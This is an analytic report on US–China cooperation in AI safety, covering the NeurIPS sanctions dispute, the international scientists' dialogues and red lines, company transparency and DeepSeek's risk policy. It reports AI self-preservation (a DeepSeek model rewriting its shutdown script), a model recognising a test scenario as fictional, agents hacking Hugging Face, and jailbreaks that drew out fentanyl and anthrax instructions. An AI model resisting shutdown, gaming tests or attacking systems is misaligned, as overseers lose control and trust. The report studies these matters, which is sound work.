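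The correction also rests on the foundation's own reading of the law. In 2019 the Commerce Department stated that its rules did not restrict peer review. OFAC gave NeurIPS no such assurance in 2026, and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* concludes that the present rule is therefore more fragile. If the Treasury added a large Chinese AI company to the SDN list, the company's researchers would immediately lose access to NeurIPS, as would their co-authors on any joint paper.

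### Why it matters where a paper appears

NeurIPS accepted about one in four of the 21,575 papers submitted to its 2025 meeting (NeurIPS, 2025). Hiring committees and funders who cannot judge a paper themselves often rely on the conference's selection. This reliance is more formal in China, where the China Computer Federation sorts conferences into classes A, B and C, and universities use the classes when deciding promotions and assessing performance (NetEase, *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, 2026).

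A scientific society can therefore affect where people publish without forbidding anything. Suppose a student in California and a lecturer in Shanghai have written a paper together. The student wants it at NeurIPS, where American employers will notice it. The lecturer hopes to apply for a CAST project, but NeurIPS papers no longer count in those applications. They may disagree over the venue, or the lecturer may prefer a Chinese co-author next time.

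CAST's decision is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. It applies only to one year's conference and CAST's own funding, and it does not tell universities how to treat the papers. CAST also promised to recognize a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly. But a young lecturer cannot be sure that a promotion committee will read the statement that precisely. Some scientists did not submit papers because they worried about how it would look.

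Authors can avoid the problem by submitting to ICML or ICLR, the two conferences closest to NeurIPS in standing. Both are also run by American nonprofits subject to the same sanctions law, but CAST's measures do not mention them. A joint safety paper that would have gone to NeurIPS can go to ICLR a few months later and count in both countries. The direct harm to cooperation is therefore fairly small, unless a similar dispute arises at those conferences.

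The dispute's long-term effect may be larger. Within weeks, CAST and other national bodies had approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive, a scientist involved in one of the conferences told The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organizing committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If the best Chinese work moves to conferences that few Western researchers attend, Western safety researchers will still be able to read much of it online but will have fewer chances to meet the people who did it.

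It is uncertain how much the official rankings affect where Chinese researchers submit papers. The China Computer Federation lowered IJCAI, another large AI conference, from class A to class B, yet Chinese researchers sent more than 4,000 papers to its 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total. NetEase takes this as a sign that people overestimate the rankings' effect. However, researchers usually submit to IJCAI in January, and NetEase's article dates the debate about the demotion only to the "past few months" before late August. Many may have submitted before they heard of the demotion, so the 2027 figures would be a better test.

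### Chinese participation in 2026

Chinese researchers and NeurIPS both had a great deal to lose if the researchers left. The Wire China, citing an analysis by AI World, reported that in 2025 China overtook the US in the number of papers at the conference and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes only 12% to 15% of the accepted papers to mainland institutions, which is hard to reconcile with AI World's analysis. AI World's analysis fits better with the figures for ICLR in April 2026, where Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of the author affiliations on most papers and 30% on the few chosen for talks, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Authors had submitted those papers before the dispute.

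NeurIPS also depends on volunteers. The 2025 conference needed 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs to oversee them. NeurIPS does not publish their nationalities, but if a tenth of them had withdrawn, the organizers would have had to replace more than 2,000 people.

The conference opened in Sydney on December 6, 2026, with further sites in Atlanta and Paris. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports 7,896 papers in the main track and about 35,000 attendees. No figures for Chinese submissions, acceptances or attendance seem to be available yet.

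The total still allows a rough check. If Chinese institutions produced 40% of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, as their share at ICLR might suggest, they had about 2,100 papers and everyone else had about 3,200. If the Chinese number had halved in 2026, the others would have had to produce more than 6,800, over twice as many as the year before. That seems unlikely in a single year, so a mass boycott probably did not happen. The number of accepted papers rose by about half, which could easily hide a smaller boycott. Somebody could use the recorded affiliations to repeat AI World's count and compare China's share with its share at ICLR in April.

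The organizers invited Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak on December 8. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he was the first invited speaker at the main venue from a mainland Chinese university or research institute.

Even good registration figures would not show how many Chinese researchers attended. At IJCAI in Bremen in August, 669 people had registered from China, two more than from Germany, but NetEase's reporter saw far fewer in the halls. An Bo, who helped select the papers, attributed much of the difference to the German consulate in Guangzhou, which had refused many visas. Both countries' rules allowed these researchers to publish their papers, but they could not go to Bremen to discuss them.

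## Meetings and joint reports by scientists

Many Chinese researchers could not get visas for Bremen, but a small group of senior scientists from China and the West has met every year since 2023 to discuss extreme risks from AI. These scientists and the experts on a few similar projects have written joint statements, a glossary and long reports, but have run hardly any experiments together.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

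The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first International Dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before governments met at Bletchley (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023)). All four also attended the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026.

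| Meeting | Local partner | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | None | Coordinated work on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines that AI systems should not cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Checks against AI systems that deceive their makers |
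| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum organizes the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. American foundations provide at least part of its funding. Open Philanthropy, which funds much Western work on AI risk, recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 for the forum's policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

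The participants talk for a day or more, then agree on and sign a statement, which they often present to people in power. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, and in Venice they met policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who went to Beijing, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety. This agreement is less surprising because scientists who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to attend such a meeting or sign its statement.

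Some signatories work for AI developers. The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. The signatory lists for the first four meetings include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The signatories signed as individuals, so their signatures do not bind any company.

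The Shanghai statement was the first to treat loss of control as a present problem. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly placed it in the future. The scientists in Shanghai wrote that some systems already show the ability and the tendency to "undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require developers to test advanced models before release and monitor them afterward. They also called for an international body to coordinate red lines that outsiders can verify, and for more research on systems that are safe by design.

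Deception by AI models matters for cooperation because test results are worth sharing only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model detects that it is being tested and conceals its abilities, Chinese and American laboratories can exchange scores in good faith and still misjudge what it can do.

In London, the scientists turned to misuse. They predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states had before. They asked governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on the levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Most of these measures count as coordination, since each country can carry them out at home.

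Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and in its official Chinese translation, and the two versions differ. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese version.

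The English and Chinese texts also define non-state actors differently, which could matter in a negotiation. The English text defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorization. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could therefore count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. The US has accused Chinese companies of this kind of hacking, so officials would have to settle the definition before using the term in an agreement.

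### What would breach the Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement is the easiest to examine because its 24 signatories tried to specify what no AI system should do. The full text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The last column of the table below gives made-up cases in which the wording could be disputed.

| No AI system should | Undefined words | A hard case |
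|---|---|---|
| be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | "explicit", "assistance" | A manager approves a project, and an agent then builds a better model alone |
| take actions to unduly increase its power and influence | "unduly" | An agent gives itself extra permissions to finish a task |
| substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | "substantially" | A model saves an expert a month but is no use to a novice |
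| be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses | "autonomously", "serious" | A person chooses the target, and the model does the rest |
| be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | "consistently" | A model hides an ability in one test out of five |

Three of the lines forbid an ability, so a developer could cross them without causing any harm. This is sensible, because a regulator can test for an ability before a model is released, but it also makes the lines strict. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the losses may or may not have been "serious", but under the Beijing wording a developer crosses the line if such agents could cause serious losses.

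Developers have probably crossed that line, judging by what the scientists themselves have written. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and a system that can do this unaided could surely cause large financial losses. Yet the signatories did not mention the red lines or say that any had been crossed. They proposed tests, delayed releases and identity checks for users, which would manage an ability that the Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit.

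Under the Beijing statement, developers should also "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one, and nobody can yet prove mathematically how a large model will behave. The signatories did not specify whom a developer must convince. Six months later, in Venice, they named the developer's domestic authorities, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* records.

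Developers and government funders should also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Outsiders would struggle to check whether they did, because companies rarely publish these budgets and because work like reinforcement learning from human feedback could count as either safety or capability research.

Governments would register large models and training runs. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. The signatories did not say who would conduct the audits or rule on breaches. They called for methods to make the lines measurable before any system came close to crossing them, so they probably meant the list as a starting point for negotiation.

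### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. The most detailed recent account is Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest. Li, a recent graduate in international relations, counts twelve rounds of talks involving nearly 40 experts. Funding comes from the Berggruen Institute, which also co-hosted the Venice dialogue, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity.

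The two institutions' main product is a glossary, which they published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side, so neither side has to accept the other's. This is useful in a field where *anquan* can mean safety or security. The two governments now need something similar for AI incidents.

Li argues that the glossary defines AI terms more precisely than anything the US government has produced, but quotes no definitions for readers to compare. Li also notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency.

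The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons falls within the subject of the talks, which may have influenced it. But the US had already adopted that principle for its own forces in 2022, so American officials did not need the talks to arrive at it.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government held a conference in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Li counts 88 signatories to the resulting report, the Singapore Consensus, which divides the field into assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release.

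A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper and Mindermann (2026) with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI and others. The update adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures that prevention does not stop. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions.

The contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. All took part as individuals. People from the British and EU governments' AI bodies also contributed, but no one from the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

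A companion report on AI agents comes closer to sharing actual practice, because it draws on what developers told its writers about their own methods. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and ensuring that a person can interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes rules in the US, China, Singapore and the EU, as well as technical methods from industry. Engineers in China or the West could use the report without knowing anyone on the other side.

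Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing much of this research, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, benefits everyone at "little to no competitive cost". That is too optimistic for some items on their list. Harder tests of hacking ability and more reliable agents, for example, can also give a developer stronger models or better products. Their point that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents is more convincing. If they are right, developers' failure to use those methods is a bigger problem than a shortage of shared research.

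### Chinese participation in the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular summary of the evidence on advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, so nominating a panel member does not mean a government endorses the findings.

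The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang among its authors, along with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who appears among the government nominees. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a personal newsletter post, China backed the report but the US declined to. American scientists, including Russell, still contributed.

Contributing to this report requires less agreement than signing a statement on red lines. The report's writers can describe conflicting evidence without resolving it, whereas the signatories of a short statement must all accept its wording. The report is therefore better evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can assess the same facts together than that they want the same rules.

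### Whom the participants answer to

Eight institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two government-linked research bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In July 2025 an official of China's economic planning agency said the institutions had set up the association with government support. Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation of that support.

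The association says it represents China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). In July 2026 the association brought together more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants in Shanghai to discuss evaluations and standards. Yao told them that open methods and reproducible evaluations build trust.

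Li writes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. State ties alone do not settle this, since the British and American institutes are government bodies too. It matters more whether the association's members can publish a result that embarrasses their government or a favored company. Chinese scientists have less protection than British ones, who can take a dispute with the institute to the press or to Parliament. State ties are also useful, because people close to the government can bring foreign ideas to its attention.

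Chinese participants also have reasons for doubt. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong), a Tsinghua researcher warns that verification cannot take all politics out of the technology, citing where red lines are placed and where test data comes from as examples. Stricter rules for open-weight models would hurt Chinese companies more than most American ones. A Chinese official could therefore suspect that a proposal to delay open releases serves American business, even if the scientists behind it have no such aim.

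Published Chinese criticism of the dialogues' funders seems to be rare. But Chinese law has put foreign nonprofits under police supervision since 2017, so the authorities clearly distrust foreign money in general. American foundations pay for the Safe AI Forum and part of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and no Chinese funder appears to contribute a comparable share. A Chinese co-funder with a say in the agenda would reduce some of this distrust, though it might increase suspicion in Washington.

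### Whether the meetings have changed anything

If the meetings had an effect, it was most likely on the rules for developers of general-purpose models that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The rules set red lines and early-warning levels for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI, all of which resemble items on the Beijing list. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 models against these thresholds.

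The dialogues could have had some influence on the rules, since Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, first proposed red and yellow lines in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting. But he could also have taken the idea from American developers, who had begun publishing similar thresholds in 2023. Even if the dialogues did inspire the rules, the testing was not joint research with the West, because both organizations are based in China.

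The dialogues could also have influence through Chinese standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports on a standards group, chaired by Zhou, that first met in March 2026. Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement, is a vice-chair, alongside people from state security bodies. Zhou called for countries to explore recognizing each other's evaluation results, which would save a developer from repeating the same test in two countries. But CAICT would probably have had a seat without the dialogues, so a future standard that used a dialogue's wording would be better evidence of their influence.

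Senior Chinese officials have heard from the scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who attended the Shanghai dialogue, also met the city's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice-minister of science. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly of "loss of control" over AI. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of such risks specific to AI. He may not have meant the same thing by the phrase as safety researchers do.

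Participants have less access to policymakers in Washington. Li claims that the people at the International Dialogues are the same people who advise their governments, but also that American participants in Track II talks are largely separate from the people who shape American AI policy. The second claim fits better with the Trump administration's dislike of global AI rules.

In April, the scientists' London statement called it "essential" for leading countries to have arrangements for sharing information on AI-enabled threats. The US took up the subject in September, when it proposed an incident channel to China and hoped for protocols on non-state actors. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face between April and September, which gave US officials a strong reason of their own to act.

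Critics think the dialogues may do harm. Futurism found the Venice statement relatively vague about what the risks are. In late 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, made the more serious charge that Chinese promises on safety, "amplified by well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI, went beyond what Chinese companies did. Using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, the project got DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI closed the project's accounts after a single such prompt.

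Colville also quotes an expert commentary on a Chinese government safety framework, according to which one of the framework's purposes is to "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. This is good evidence that the government sees a commercial benefit in a reputation for safety. The tests show less about the dialogues, because no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba was among the signatories, and informal tests of a few models cannot show how Chinese developers compare with Western ones overall.

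The organizers do not seem to have answered Colville directly, but their published work contains part of an answer. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, so they were not endorsing anyone's practices. Concordia AI has also called Chinese companies' 2025 safety disclosures "relatively generic" and questioned how China would carry out its plan for global AI governance.

A joint test would be a more complete answer. Dong wants scientists in China, the US and elsewhere to work out together which AI abilities to test and how to check them without exposing weights or trade secrets. They could start by testing one Chinese and one American open-weight model for deception, running the same tests in both countries and publishing all the results, including those that embarrass their own side.

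## What companies publish about safety and what they keep secret

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) publish the weights of their leading models, so researchers setting up a joint test of a Chinese and an American model could obtain the Chinese one more easily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the weights of their leading models private but publish much longer safety reports. Researchers need both the weights and a detailed safety report to understand how a model behaves and why.

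The table compares seven companies as of early December 2026. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for finding dangerous abilities in its models and responding to them. Much of the information on test results and frameworks comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, which collected evidence up to June 3.

| Company and recent model | Weights | Training methods | Safety test results | Safety framework |
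|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) | Private | Few details | Long reports, strong on AI research and deception | Published |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Private | Few details | Long reports, broad range of tests | Published |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Private | Few details | Long reports | Published |
| DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash) | Public | Detailed papers, little on data | Some, in its papers | Published in December 2026 |
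| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Public | Report on K3, no datasets | Hacking scores | Apparently none |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2) | Public | Technical reports | Few | None as of June 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Public, except for the largest models | Technical reports | Few | None as of June 2026 |

Companies that make their models public differ in how much they release and what they let others do with it. In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 along with a technical report and some of its software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It described how it had collected its training data but did not release the data, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. The weights also came with a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open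 (with an asterisk)*. DeepSeek, by contrast, mostly uses the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with a model.

Chinese companies seldom publish safety results for a particular model. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had one by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count must include many minor versions, since nine companies can't have built 857 flagship models in under six years, and a Western lab might not write a separate report for each minor version either. The share is probably higher for each company's best models. The companies may also have tested models without publishing the results.

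### What outsiders can do with weights and with reports

Researchers who download a model's weights can repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, retrain the model to see how easily they can remove its safeguards, or examine its internal activity while it answers a dangerous question.

They can also test the model without the filters that a company puts around its own service. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model both ways, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. People who download the weights don't get these filters. CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users who run it themselves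 can get around its safeguards.

With an open model, researchers can also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that an outside laboratory found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had written in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. A score alone would not have shown this. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model in 2024, partly because rivals can train their own models on such text.

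A model's weights don't show what the developer trained it on, what the developer tried and abandoned, or what went wrong when its own staff used the model. A safety report can cover all of this, but readers have to trust the company because they can't rerun the tests with the filters off, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. Some outside testers get early access, but the company chooses them and sets the terms.

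Together, the two habits favor Western researchers. A team in London can examine the internals of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a team in Shanghai can at most send questions to Claude, and Anthropic restricts even that. In July 2026 British and American government testers jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills, apparently before Moonshot had published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results. According to the newsletter Import AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests included Western models and produced findings similar to those of Western labs. But the laboratory could not have studied the internals of the closed models.

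### Why the companies publish different things

Chinese developers turned to open weights when they were behind. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company with few chips and little reputation abroad could win users by giving its model away and letting others pay for the computers to run it. The leading American labs soon had paying customers, and publishing their weights would have given their product to competitors.

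A company that has published a model's weights loses little by also publishing its methods, because anyone who downloads the model can already see how its parts fit together. A paper on the design also earns the company a scientific reputation. A closed lab that published the same paper would reveal some of the information it protects by keeping its weights private.

The Chinese government encourages open release. The China Media Project traces open source as a national strategy to the five-year plan of 2021, and argued in late 2025 that the strategy could no longer be reversed. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and found that the phase of charging for it had begun. But Alibaba keeps its largest models closed and Moonshot restricts the license for K3, so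 both seem to weigh openness against revenue. DeepSeek now says it may withhold weights for safety reasons, which suggests that the policy is less rigid than the China Media Project thought.

Law explains more of the difference in safety reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that Western labs published fuller frameworks as deadlines under EU and American state laws approached. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers of many AI services in China must file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. The public doesn't see these filings. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the state-linked research academy CAICT also tests Chinese companies' models and has found serious risks, but it leaves the names out of most of the results it reports. Officials in Beijing may therefore know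 a good deal about Chinese models that foreign safety researchers can't find out.

### What a safety measure gives away

A lab that wants to stop its model from helping someone make a nerve agent might start by writing a rule for what the model should refuse. The lab loses almost nothing by publishing this rule, and Anthropic publishes detailed descriptions of how its models should behave.

Next, the lab may remove dangerous chemistry from the training data. It can say so with little risk, but a list of the removed documents would show where its data came from, which can be awkward. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a disclosure in which DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data held many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of this training. Anyone who accuses the company of distillation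 can still cite the admission. The disclosure also mentions e-books but doesn't make clear how DeepSeek got them, a question that would interest copyright owners.

The lab then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't explain this training in detail without revealing some of its techniques. It may also add a separate program, a filter, that blocks such requests. The lab can easily share the idea behind the filter, but the exact settings would help an attacker get past it, so the lab might show them only to researchers it trusts.

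Finally, the lab tests the model. Publishing an overall score gives away little about how the lab built the model, but a bad score is embarrassing. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that users could talk its model out of its safeguards up to three times as often as they could with comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The China Media Project then used the figure against DeepSeek, which would have avoided this criticism by not publishing it. The test questions need more protection than the score, because a developer that trains on them can get a good result without making its model safer.

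Attacks that still work are the hardest findings to publish, and companies that release their models' weights have more reason than closed labs to keep such attacks secret. A closed lab can fix the weakness before describing the attack. DeepSeek, which releases its weights, can fix its own service but not the copies that people have already downloaded, so a published attack could help criminals for as long as anyone uses that version.

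### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot showed in October 2026 that a company can describe a safety measure without revealing much. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated tasks used to train the model (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). The aim was to avoid releasing a model better at hacking than any that people could already download.

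Moonshot also published scores from its own test of exploiting real software flaws, which Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the hacking material undid only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3. A model that writes and corrects code well can probably work out much of hacking without being taught it. Moonshot still achieved its stated aim on this test, since K3.1 Pro is slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's open-weight model and would have been better if Moonshot had kept the material. The achievement is modest, because a criminal can download the DeepSeek model instead.

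The measure seems to have done Moonshot little harm. On a test of coding agents, the company reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Competitors could learn from the announcement what kind of data Moonshot had removed and how much difference this made, but not what data it had kept.

Outsiders can check part of this by running their own hacking tests on the released model and by retraining it on hacking material to see how quickly the lost ability comes back. The retraining matters more, because a serious attacker would try it too. Outsiders can't check the 90.5% figure, because Moonshot hasn't shared the other version. A Western developer of open-weight models could repeat the comparison on a smaller model and publish both versions.

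Sharing the hacking test itself may become harder. Baptista reported that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. Such rules might cover Moonshot's test, and the company would then need permission to send it to a researcher in Britain.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

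Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that they collected in April 2024. These included laws, standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and sorted 430 passages into categories of risk and governance. They rated the overlap in each category as strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views or priorities.

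The overlap was strong on unreliable AI, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting many different groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits. It was weak on information disclosure, which fits the companies' different habits.

The moderate ratings don't reflect some large differences. American documents assessed whether a model helps someone build a chemical weapon more than an internet search does. CAICT's tests listed hazardous chemicals under forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing to name a poison and still help a chemist who asks in technical language. American companies promised outside audits as a check on themselves, whereas an Alibaba white paper treated an outside auditor as an option for companies unable to do the work themselves.

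The study is a weak comparison of companies, because 115 of the 241 Chinese passages come from company documents but only 22 of the 189 American ones do. Most of the American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from an order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since revoked. The researchers settled disagreements about how to categorize passages by discussion and did not measure how often they had disagreed. Their main finding, that the two sides worried about many of the same things, is probably sound. However, they found little Chinese concern about persuasion by AI, and less concern about loss of control than in the US. DeepSeek has since named both among its four main risks.

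### From voluntary commitments to DeepSeek's policy

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would test for it, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither Zhipu nor Mistral, a French signatory, had published a framework by June 2026.

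In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, and others joined later. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. The commitments resemble the Seoul text but do not require companies to publish thresholds, so outsiders would find it harder to show that a company had broken them. The alliance works with CAICT, which could check compliance through its tests, though the public would not learn from anonymous results which companies had failed.

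The framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets the thresholds that the industry commitments lack. It did not bind companies when it was published in July 2025. But ChinaTechNews reports that on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own risk policy that refers to the red lines in version 2.0 of the framework.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which it calls "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same term and nearly the same four headings, so DeepSeek may have been writing for European regulators as well. If so, EU law has brought a Chinese company's rules closer to those of Western labs without any contact between the companies.

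The policy divides models into tiers for each kind of risk, according to the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*:

| Tier | Ability of the new model | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
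| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and a sufficient, internally recorded margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish the way downloaders will run it, without the filters that protect its own service. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

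The tiers measure how much a release would add to what people can already get, so a model's tier can change as other companies release models. A DeepSeek model that matches today's best closed models at hacking belongs in L3. If OpenAI releases a model that is better at hacking next month, the DeepSeek model may drop to L2 even though it is no safer. The red lines should stay fixed, which limits this problem for L2 models.

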